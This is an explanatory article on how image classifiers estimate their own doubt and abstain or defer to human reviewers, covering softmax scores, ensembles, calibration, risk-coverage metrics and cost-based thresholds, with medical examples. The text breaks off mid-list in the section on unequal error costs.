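# Abstention, uncertainty and deferral to humans in image recognition

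## What it means for an image recogniser to abstain or defer

An image recogniser is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as a species, a road sign or a diagnosis. Most recognisers label every picture, including those they are likely to get wrong. A recogniser that abstains gives no label when the risk of error looks too high. A system that defers passes the picture to a human reviewer, whose answer becomes the system's answer. Much of the work on abstention and deferral concerns medicine, where a wrong label can do serious harm, but both have uses elsewhere. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the example of online content moderation, where a model catches clearly prohibited material and people judge the ambiguous cases.

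The idea predates modern image recognition. C. K. Chow was already studying rules for rejecting doubtful cases in 1970, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought the idea to deep networks, the layered programs that learn from labelled examples and now do most image recognition.

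### How a picture becomes a label

A small medical study supplies a concrete task. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, trained a network on smartphone photographs from Korean emergency departments. It has three labels: urticaria (hives), herpes zoster (shingles) and cellulitis, a bacterial infection of the skin. For each photograph the last layer of the network produces three raw scores, one per label. A function called softmax then turns these into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

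p(label) = exp(raw score of that label) ÷ sum of exp(raw score) over all labels

The program converts raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, for instance, into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, then returns the label with the largest number. It was right on 96 of 100 photographs from a hospital that had contributed no training data.

This procedure cannot return "none of these". It picks the label with the largest of three numbers that sum to 1, so even a picture of a floor would get a label, with a score of at least one third. Softmax also uses only the differences between the raw scores, not their overall level, so −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9 give the same 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. A photograph that fits all three labels badly can therefore get the same output as one that fits urticaria fairly well. Lee and colleagues point out that a picture of contact dermatitis, a drug eruption or a deep vein thrombosis would still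 receive one of the three labels.

The top number often does not drop for such pictures. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, a melanoma classifier's confidence was similar for actual melanomas and for two skin conditions absent from its training. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, started from a blank canvas and changed a few pixels at a time to raise the score of a chosen label. With no more than about 2% of the pixels changed, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, gave the nearly blank image a confident label. These pictures were built to fool the network, and no camera would take them, but they show that a high score requires no recognisable content. A radiologist in Liège complained to Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, that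 "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

### Answering, abstaining and deferring

To withhold a label, a system needs a doubt score, a number for each image that should be higher when the model is more likely to be wrong. The simplest doubt score is one minus the highest softmax value. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) sets out the matching rule, which returns the label if the highest softmax value reaches a single threshold and otherwise returns a special symbol that means "rejected".

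Suppose the skin classifier has a threshold of 0.80. It labels a photograph of hives "urticaria" with a score of 1.00, so the program gives that answer. Its top label for a photograph of cellulitis is also urticaria, but with a score of 0.73. This was a real error in the study, and a heat map of the regions behind the result highlighted a toenail and the edge of the picture. A program that must always answer would report hives, and a patient with a bacterial infection might go without an antibiotic. If the program abstains, the staff see no label. Abstention doesn't determine what happens next, so somebody may retake the photograph or call a dermatologist, or nobody may look at it again. If the system defers, it sends the photograph to a particular reviewer, such as the emergency physician on duty, and records her label as the system's answer.

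The distinction affects how errors and human effort are counted. When a recogniser abstains, the image gets no label and is left out of an error rate for the answered images. When it defers, a person spends time labelling the image, and that label may be wrong. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) makes much the same distinction, with deferral usually falling back on a human expert whose performance enters the model explicitly, and abstention often falling back on an automatic default. Many authors use the two words interchangeably. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe the photographs below their threshold as "deferred", but strictly these were abstentions, because they worked out the thresholds afterwards and sent no photographs to a reviewer on that basis.

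### Two kinds of doubt

A model's prediction can be uncertain because its training was inadequate or because the picture does not contain the answer. Statisticians call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty.

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the first kind with a classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat. It classifies dogs well but gets many cats wrong. Retraining it with more cat pictures reduces both its errors and its uncertainty. An example of the second kind would be a photograph of a mole so underexposed that the mole's border is invisible. More training pictures would not recover the border, because a benign mole and a malignant one would produce the same pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this condition as having several plausible answers, and shows that it can be detected by having many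 people label the same picture. In one collection of small photographs, between 47 and 63 people labelled each picture, and they agreed completely on some pictures and disagreed on others.

The literature on rejection uses a similar pair of terms, ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the model withholds a label because more than one fits the image. In novelty rejection, it does so because the image resembles little in the training set. The two pairs don't match exactly, because Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguity the case where the model is too simple to draw the right boundary between labels. A better model would help in that case, but more data would not.

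More training data reduces a model's doubt only if the data are relevant to the question. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which every training example comes from one region and the question concerns another, about which the first region carries no information. More examples from the first region leave the answer as uncertain as a coin toss, while one labelled example from the second removes the doubt. Similarly, a clinic that photographs only forearms may learn nothing about scalps from another thousand forearms. Doubt in the image is also not quite as permanent as its definition suggests. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce it, which for a skin photograph would mean better light and a second exposure, or asking the patient whether the rash itches.

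A human reviewer may well help with the first kind of doubt, because she was trained differently from the model. The skin study gives a very small example. In three of the program's four errors, the heat map lay mostly outside the lesion, on background skin, clothing or that toenail. Nine members of staff, working without the program, labelled the same four pictures correctly in 35 of 36 readings, so the pictures did contain enough information for a correct answer. The study included only sharp photographs with the lesion in the centre, so the second kind of doubt was unlikely to arise.

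The reviewer of the underexposed mole image sees the same black pixels as the model. Nalisnick and colleagues argue more generally that nobody who has only the picture can do better, on average, than a predictor that gives exactly the right probability of every label for any picture. Real models fall short of this ideal, so a reviewer with the same picture may do better than they do. To improve on a model that reached the ideal, she would need information from outside the picture, such as the patient's history.

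*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that this limit is real. The researchers showed six very experienced dermatologists a mix of skin-lesion images that five networks had all misclassified and images that all five had got right. The dermatologists' accuracy was 66.2% on the images the networks had got right and 29.6% on those they had misclassified. Blur explains only part of the difficulty, because the 29.6% excludes images the dermatologists had flagged as poor. Where the researchers could trace the source of the true label for the difficult images, it was nearly always a tissue sample, which provides information that a photograph doesn't contain. The study did not test deferral, because images that all five networks misclassify don't necessarily have high doubt scores, but it suggests that human reviewers may also struggle with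 some of the images deferred to them.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Accuracy alone does not adequately describe a model that can withhold labels. Coverage is the share of images the model answers itself, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. At the 0.80 threshold, the skin classifier answered 94 of 100 photographs and got 92 right, for a coverage of 94% and a selective risk of 2.1%. At 0.99, it answered 88 and got 87 right, so coverage fell to 88% and selective risk to 1.1%.

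The two figures belong together. A model that answers only the easiest picture in a thousand can have a selective risk of zero. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of 2%, with 99.9% probability, and the price was a coverage of just under 60%. (Their count treats an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses.)

A recogniser is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% should be correct. Lee and colleagues checked this by grouping their photographs by the recorded top number. The answers were right for 83 of the 84 photographs at 1.00, nine of the ten between 0.80 and 0.99, and four of the six below 0.80. This is the desired pattern, but groups of ten and six are far too small to be reliable evidence.

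Good calibration lets a hospital read a score as a chance of error, but it doesn't ensure that the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the program had given all 100 photographs a score of 96%, it would have been perfectly calibrated on them, but the scores would have been useless for choosing which photographs to hand over.

### Team accuracy

Selective risk leaves out the deferred images altogether, so a deferring system needs a measure that covers everything. Nalisnick and colleagues use a loss that charges the model's error when the model answers and the human's error when the system defers. Counting each error as 1 and averaging over all images gives the team accuracy:

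team accuracy = coverage × model accuracy on answered images + (1 − coverage) × human accuracy on deferred images

It is easy to get the final term wrong by using the reviewer's average accuracy instead of their accuracy on the deferred images. In an invented example, a model answers 900 of 1,000 images with 98% accuracy and defers the other 100, on which it would have been 60% accurate. The reviewer is 95% accurate on average images but 70% accurate on the deferred ones.

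| | Right among the 900 | Right among the 100 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 882 | 60 | 94.2% |
| With the reviewer, at her true 70% | 882 | 70 | 95.2% |
| With the reviewer, at an assumed 95% | 882 | 95 | 97.7% |

The gain over the model alone is the deferred share multiplied by the difference between human and model accuracy on the deferred images, here 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.60), or one percentage point. Using the reviewer's overall accuracy instead of her accuracy on these images would give an inflated estimate of 3.5 points. If she scored below 60% on these images, deferral would make the system less accurate than the model alone, even if her overall accuracy were high.

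If the reviewer's 95% accuracy holds for all 1,000 images, she would get 950 right working alone, against 952 for the team. Nearly all the benefit of the team is then that it saves her work, since she reads 100 images instead of 1,000.

A deferral policy therefore needs evidence for three claims. The first is that the doubt score finds the model's errors. In the example, the 100 deferred images contain 40 of the model's 58 errors, whereas 100 random images would contain about six. The skin classifier's score failed to flag one case of shingles, which it labelled urticaria with a confidence of 1.00, and none of the thresholds in the study would have deferred it. The second claim is that the human does better than the model on the deferred images, which has to be measured on those images. The third is that the gain is worth the cost. In the example, 100 human readings produced ten more correct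 labels, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a reading and the harm a wrong label does.

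## How a model scores its own doubt about an image

Researchers have built doubt scores from a network's output probabilities, the disagreement between several networks, and the distance between an image and the training images.

### Scores from the output probabilities

The cheapest doubt scores reuse the softmax probabilities. If p₁ is the largest probability and p₂ the second largest, the usual choices are:

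- Maximum softmax probability: doubt = 1 − p₁
- Margin: doubt = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)
- Entropy: doubt = −Σ p(label) × ln p(label), summed over all labels

The maximum softmax probability uses only the probability of the top label. The margin is the gap between the top two probabilities. Entropy uses the probabilities of all the labels. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels share it equally. The three scores can therefore disagree about which of two images is more uncertain.

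| | Urticaria | Shingles | Cellulitis | 1 − p₁ | 1 − (p₁ − p₂) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Photograph B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.04 |

Photographs A and B have the same maximum softmax probability, so they are equally uncertain by that measure. A is more uncertain when measured by margin, because its two most probable labels have almost equal probabilities, while B is more uncertain when measured by entropy, because its probability is more spread out.

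With only two labels, the three scores always rank images in the same order, because p₂ is 1 − p₁. With more labels, the rankings often differ only slightly. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared maximum softmax probability with entropy on 10,000 photographs in ten classes, and the two rankings were almost identical.

These scores need no extra training or data and take a few arithmetic operations per image. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in 2017 that the maximum softmax probability separates right answers from wrong ones well above chance. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that careful evaluations since then have found that elaborate alternatives rarely do this better.

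### Ensembles and distances

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn from the same images but start from different random settings. The program runs a new image through each network and averages the probabilities. The entropy of that average can serve as a doubt score, and a variant isolates the disagreement between the networks:

disagreement = entropy of the average probabilities − average of the networks' own entropies

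Suppose two networks both give a mole 0.50 for benign and 0.50 for malignant. Each network's entropy is 0.69, and so is the entropy of their average, so the disagreement is zero. For another mole, one network gives 0.95 for benign and the other gives 0.05. The average is again 0.50 and 0.50, and its entropy is 0.69, but each network's own entropy is only 0.20, so the disagreement is 0.49. In principle, the doubt about the first mole comes from the image, while better training could reduce the doubt about the second.

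An ensemble of five networks requires five rounds of training and five passes for every image. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) proposes a substitute that trains only one network, saves copies of it at several points during training and compares their predictions. Ensembles can also miss errors, because networks that learned from the same images can make the same mistakes. Cino and colleagues found skin images that all five of their networks misclassified. If the networks confidently give such an image the same wrong label, their disagreement is close to zero.

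Distance scores use the inside of the network. Just before the last layer, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, called features, and similar images tend to get similar lists. Gogulapati's network has 512 features, and the distance score takes four steps:

1. Run 1,000 labelled reference images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. Rescale every feature so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
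3. Average the features of each class to find its centre.
4. For a new image, measure the distance to the centre of the class the network has predicted.

If u is the new image's rescaled feature list and c is the centre of the predicted class, then

distance = √( (1/512) × Σ (uᵢ − cᵢ)² )

More refined distance scores include the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features, and nearest-neighbour scores, which measure the distance to individual training images instead of a centre. All of them need access to the network's internal features and a stored set of reference images, so a hospital that buys a closed product and sees only its output cannot use them. They add little computing time. In Gogulapati's study, a score that combined distance with two other scores took 0.008 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.268 for the network itself.

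### The risk-coverage curve and its area

To compare doubt scores, researchers sort test images from least to most doubt and look at where the errors fall. One summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right answer. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that rank every error above every right answer give 1.

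The AUROC does not tell a hospital how many errors to expect at a given coverage. For that, researchers draw a risk-coverage curve. They let the model answer only the image with the least doubt, then the two with the least doubt, and so on until it answers everything, and they plot selective risk against coverage at each step. The area under this curve, or AURC, is the average of those selective risks:

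AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) ÷ N

where R_k is the error rate among the k images with the least doubt, and N is the number of images. A lower area is better.

Suppose a model classifies five images and gets three right and two wrong. Sorted from least to most doubtful, its answers are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. As the model answers one more image at a time in that order, the selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. Their average, which is the area under the risk-coverage curve, is 0.197. A perfect doubt score would put both errors last, but the area would still be 0.13 because the model eventually answers those images too. Many authors subtract this minimum and report the excess area, here 0.067.

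Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the area gives far too much weight to errors with the lowest doubt scores. Two more orderings of the same five images illustrate the problem. The table counts a pair as misplaced if a wrong answer has a lower doubt score than a right one.

| Score | Answers, from least to most doubt | Misplaced pairs | AURC | AUGRC |
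|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 1 of 6 | 0.197 | 0.16 |
| 2 | wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 3 of 6 | 0.497 | 0.24 |
| 3 | right, wrong, wrong, right, right | 4 of 6 | 0.413 | 0.28 |

Score 3 puts more pairs in the wrong order than score 2, yet it has the better AURC because score 2 ranks an error first. That error makes the selective risk 100% when coverage is one image, 50% at two images and 33% at three, and AURC includes all of these values in its average.

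Traub and colleagues propose dividing the errors so far by the number of all images, including those the model has not answered. For score 2 this gives 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, which average 0.24. They call the result the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve), and it measures how often an error slips through, averaged over all thresholds. On a large test set it depends only on the model's accuracy and the AUROC:

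AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

It therefore improves whenever either of them improves and the other stays the same, which the AURC does not guarantee.

The choice of measure affects published comparisons. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 doubt scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. In one comparison, AURC gave a better score to the method with both lower accuracy and poorer ranking, because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

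Both areas average over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. A clinic that wants the model to answer 90% of images should look at the selective risk at 90% coverage. Traub and colleagues accept that selective risk is informative once someone has fixed the threshold, and their proposal is for comparing methods.

### Why calibration is a different property

Doubling every doubt score would leave the AUROC and both areas unchanged, because they depend only on the order of the images. Calibration depends on the numbers themselves. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups by their stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

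ECE = Σ (images in group ÷ all images) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

The table shows the stated confidence of two invented models on five images in a task with two labels. Both models get the first four right and the last one wrong.

| Image | Answer | Model A | Model B | Model B after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 2 | right | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
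| 3 | right | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 4 | right | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Average | 80% right | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated on these images, but no threshold can separate its error from its right answers. Model B is overconfident, with an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 80%, but a threshold of 0.97 withholds its one wrong answer and keeps the four right ones.

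Temperature scaling is the most common repair for overconfidence. It divides every raw score by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax step:

p(label) = exp(raw score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(raw score ÷ T) over all labels

Engineers choose T using labelled images that the network has not trained on, so that the probabilities match the observed accuracy. A value above 1 makes the model less confident. In the last column T is 3, which brings model B's average confidence to 79%, close to its accuracy. The order of the images does not change, but the threshold has to drop from 0.97 to about 0.75 to withhold the same image.

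Temperature scaling can change the order of images ranked by top probability, but only when there are three or more labels. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a small example. One image has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second image now ranks higher.

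Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps need finely tuned raw scores and are therefore rare. But two images change places if their confidences cross once at any temperature between 1 and the chosen one, which weakens the argument. Measurements are better evidence, and Rabanser reports them for three networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The last three columns give the excess area under the risk-coverage curve.

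| Network | ECE, plain softmax | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ensemble of five | Excess area, plain softmax | Excess area, temperature scaling | Excess area, ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

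On the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but barely changed the excess area. The ensembles reduced the excess area by 16% to 24%. Traub and colleagues note that the excess area still depends on accuracy, so if the ensembles were also more accurate, some of that reduction may not come from better ranking.

Some calibration methods can worsen the ranking of images by confidence. Histogram binning gives every image in a group the same confidence, so the scores no longer determine which of them to withhold first. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it for abstention.

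### Confidence against distance on ordinary photographs

Output probabilities and feature distances use different information, so combining them might help. Gogulapati tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The network, a ResNet-18, misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test photographs. Gogulapati compared three single scores and two combinations. Both combinations used logistic regression to estimate the chance of an error. The last two columns show the number of errors among the images the model would answer.

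| Doubt score | AUROC | AURC | Errors at 50% coverage | Errors at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.923 | 0.009 | 8 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 0.009 | 8 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 0.018 | 48 | 461 |
| Softmax and entropy combined | 0.924 | 0.009 | 8 | 282 |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 0.014 | 34 | 286 |

Misclassified photographs lay farther from the centre of their predicted class than correctly classified ones, at 0.71 on average against 0.56, so distance carried some information about errors. But adding it to the other two scores made the result worse. The difference was greatest among the confident answers, where the combined score let through 34 errors instead of 8, and had almost disappeared by 90% coverage. The confidence scores also did better when the threshold had to meet a statistical guarantee on the error rate.

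Gogulapati suggests that most confident answers have almost equal probabilities, and that the tiny differences between them still help to rank the images, so a distance term of similar size would disrupt that order. The study did not test this explanation. The combination of all three scores had a lower calibration error than the combination of two (0.019 against 0.026) but ranked errors less well.

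Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* does not test distribution shift. All its test photographs were clean and came from the same collection as the training data. It covers one training run of one network, with a deliberately simple distance, so its results are evidence against adding that distance to that model, but we can conclude little else from them.

### A known class that looks different

Distribution shift can change the images while the classes stay the same, as when a clinic buys a new camera or a road sign has snow on it. Rabanser and Papernot found that a classifier's selective accuracy fell further below the ideal as they applied stronger blur, noise and similar corruptions to CIFAR-10. They also found a shortfall when they tested a cancer classifier on tissue slides from a different hospital. The doubt score can therefore become less reliable as errors become more common.

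Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, study errors that go undetected because the model is confident. They trace part of the problem to maximum softmax probability, which compresses the features into a single number. In one of their networks, ViT-B/16, which has 768 features, small changes in 767 independent directions leave the top probability almost unchanged for any given image, so the score loses any information about errors in those directions. This applies only to small changes, and it does not show that any of the ignored directions contain useful information.

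To find out, Shin and Kim compared many ways of measuring distance. Most added little to the softmax score, because they largely measured how well the image fitted one class and not another, which the softmax score already reflects. The useful part was the remainder, and their method, Canary, isolates it in four steps:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and discard them. In ViT-B/16 this leaves 256.
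2. In what remains, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance, and the softmax score, to percentiles among correctly classified validation images, so that the two are on the same scale.
4. Combine them as w × ln(softmax percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(distance percentile), where a higher total means less doubt.

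The method sets the weight w using ordinary validation images, with no examples of shift. The weight ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 on the main networks, so the softmax score counts most. The method requires no retraining. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, it stores about 0.6 gigabytes of reference data and adds about 50 microseconds per image.

Shin and Kim tested Canary on five networks and three variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five strengths, ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, and ImageNet-R contains artistic and other renditions of the objects. This makes 77 tests per network and 385 in all. The table gives the average AUROC of Canary and three of the 19 scores it was compared with, on three of the networks.

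| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, all features | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Canary | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

The Mahalanobis distance was unreliable on its own. It told errors from right answers worse than chance on ViT-B/16, but reasonably well on the other two networks. Canary matched or improved on the maximum softmax probability in 382 of 385 tests when measured by excess area, and any drop in AUROC was at most 0.0002.

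That record is better evidence that the method is safe to add than that it catches many more errors. The average gain in AUROC was 0.0008 on ViT-B/16 and 0.0088 on EfficientNet-B4. Gains were generally larger on networks with weaker softmax scores. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, the one with the weaker softmax score gained 0.42 percentage points and the other gained 0.08.

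Canary helped little on the hardest photographs. On ImageNet-A, it raised the AUROC of ViT-B/16 from 0.684 to 0.687 and that of an older network, ResNet-50, from 0.554 to 0.556, which is little better than chance. Shin and Kim acknowledge one cause. An altered image with features typical of the wrong class has a small distance, and if its softmax score is also high, Canary cannot detect the error.

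These results may also help explain why distance did harm in Gogulapati's study. That distance used all the features, including those the softmax score already uses, and the logistic regression set its weight to fit probabilities. Canary discards the overlapping directions and sets the weight to rank errors as well as possible. Neither study ran both versions on the same network, so this explanation is a guess.

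### A class the model has never seen

A photograph of contact dermatitis fits none of the skin classifier's three labels, so the classifier also needs a score for whether an image belongs to any known class. The maximum softmax probability, the margin and entropy are poorly suited to this because softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores, and temperature scaling does not restore it.

The energy score keeps it:

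energy = −ln( sum of exp(raw score) over all labels )

Raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 have an energy of −2.4, while −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9 have an energy of 7.6. The second image, which fits the known classes badly, therefore gets a much higher doubt score, although both images have the same softmax probabilities. Distances in feature space can also help detect unfamiliar images, because an unknown class may lie far from all the known ones. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a multi-scale version of the Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar images best for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

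The same scores tend to do poorly at finding ordinary errors. In Shin and Kim's tests, where every image belonged to a known class, the energy score had an average AUROC of 0.774 on ViT-B/16 and 0.675 on EfficientNet-B4. The maximum softmax probability did much better on both models. An unfamiliar image, such as a clear drawing of a banana, can be easy to label, and an ordinary photograph can be hard to label if it shows a cat that looks like a dog.

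*Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) argues that the word "uncertainty" covers at least three quantities: how likely the classifier is to be wrong, how unfamiliar the image is, and how reproducible the verdict on it is. (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) The paper ranked scores by how stable their verdicts were when the reference images changed, then by how well they found misclassifications, and the order almost reversed.

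A system that may receive both unusual images of known classes and images of new classes needs a separate test for each, and possibly two doubt scores. A good result on blurred or snowy pictures of known classes is no evidence that the score will flag a disease missing from the training set. Distance scores can also fail on new classes. If contact dermatitis is missing from the training set and the network gives it nearly the same features as urticaria, a known class, the distance will be small and the score won't flag the image.

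### Whether any score wins

Canary came first in 308 of Shin and Kim's 385 tests, but on CIFAR-100 a score based on the distance to the boundary between classes had a higher average AUROC on both networks they tried. That score fell as much as 0.066 below the maximum softmax probability on some of the ImageNet tests. For medical images, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites a benchmark of confidence scores under distribution shift in which no single score was best across settings.

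For detecting errors within known classes, the maximum softmax probability is a sensible default, because the network already computes it and other scores rarely do much better. An ensemble is the best-supported improvement where there is enough computing power for several networks. A hospital still has to compare the scores on its own images, because their ranking changes with the network and the data.

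Rabanser and Papernot recommend training an extra component to predict whether the model's answer is correct, and collecting several labels per image to estimate how much error is unavoidable. Their analysis counts all errors equally. They leave open how to extend it to cases where some errors, such as missing a melanoma, do more harm than others, and to images that the system should reject as unfamiliar.

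Gogulapati proposes repeating the comparison with more training runs, stronger distances and corrupted images, while keeping the thresholds from clean images. The code for the corruption test exists, but Gogulapati did not run it in the study. Shin and Kim want to add signals that could catch errors on images whose features look typical, such as the distance to a class boundary. They also want to try their method on medical images, which none of their experiments included.

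## Setting the threshold for human review

A doubt score ranks images but does not set the threshold above which the model should leave an image to a human. A hospital can base that threshold on the costs of errors and reviews, the number of images its reviewers can read, or the highest error rate it will accept.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived a threshold from two costs in 1957 and returned to it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs L, withholding an answer costs c, and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's top label has a probability p of being right, then

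expected cost of answering = L × (1 − p)

cost of withholding the answer = c

The model should withhold its answer when L × (1 − p) is greater than c, which means when

p < 1 − c ÷ L

If an error costs 100 and withholding an answer costs 2, the model should answer only when it is at least 98% likely to be right. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule as a threshold on the highest class probability, set by the relative costs. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule can have a lower expected cost, because this one picks the action with the lower expected cost for every image.

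Chow's 1970 paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose raising the threshold from 0.88 to 0.90 makes the model withhold its answer on another 1% of images. Each of those answers had between a 10% and a 12% chance of being wrong, so the share of all images that get a wrong answer falls by 0.10 to 0.12 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without labelled images. The estimate will be too low if the model is overconfident.

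Hellman and Raviv use similar reasoning to limit how many answers a model can withhold. At a threshold of t, every withheld answer has at least a 1 − t chance of being wrong, so

share withheld ≤ overall error rate ÷ (1 − t)

A calibrated model that is wrong on 4% of images will withhold at most a third of its answers at a confidence threshold of 0.88. This gives a hospital a rough upper limit on the reviewers' workload before it runs the system.

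### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Chow's rule charges the same amount for every withheld answer, whatever happens to the image next. A deferring system also has to pay for the reviewer's mistakes, which *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) includes in the system's loss. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the best rule for a fixed model, which is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking the expert. If h is the reviewer's probability of being right, then

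expected cost of deferring = c + L × (1 − h)

and the model should defer when

p < h − c ÷ L

Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 2 and the reviewer is wrong on 10% of such images. Deferring has an expected cost of 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12. Answering has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − p), where p is the model's probability of being right. This is more than 12 when p is below 0.88, so the model should defer below that threshold. At 89%, the reviewer is still slightly more accurate than the model, but a review would cost 2 and reduce the expected cost of errors by only 1.

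| Reviewer's accuracy on such images | Defer when the model's probability of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 95% | 93% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 70% | 68% |

A hospital that uses the wrong row will defer the wrong images. Suppose its reviewer is right on 95% of all images but only 70% of those that are difficult for the model. With a threshold of 0.93, the model would defer an image on which it is 85% likely to be right. The expected cost is 15 if the model answers and 32 if it defers. In a task with two labels, the top probability is never below 50%, so a model should never defer to a reviewer who is right less than half the time on difficult images. In Cino and colleagues' study, the dermatologists were right on 29.6% of the images that all five networks had misclassified.

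A single threshold on the model's probability also assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on every image. Suppose the model is 60% likely to be right about image A and the reviewer 55%, while for image B the figures are 85% and 99%. The threshold would defer A before B, but deferring A raises the chance of error from 40% to 45%, while deferring B lowers it from 15% to 1%. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that the best policy sets a threshold on the difference between the model's expected loss and the human's. To use this policy, a system has to predict the reviewer's accuracy on each new image, which requires records of the reviewer's past errors.

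All of these formulas also assume that p is a true probability. The overconfident model B in the calibration example gave five answers with confidences between 0.95 and 0.99, and one was wrong. At a threshold of 0.88, it would defer none of them, and the average cost would be 20 per image. Temperature scaling lowers its confidences to between 0.73 and 0.82, so it would defer all five, at an expected cost of 12 each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

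### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Missing a melanoma usually does more harm than sending a patient with a harmless mole for a biopsy, so a wrong answer of "benign" is usually worse than a wrong answer of "malignant". *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) points out that one threshold therefore cannot suit both answers.

Let q be the probability that the mole is malignant. Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 10 and a review costs 2, and the reviewer is wrong on 10% of malignant moles and 10% of benign ones. The expected costs are:

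- Answer "benign": 100 × q
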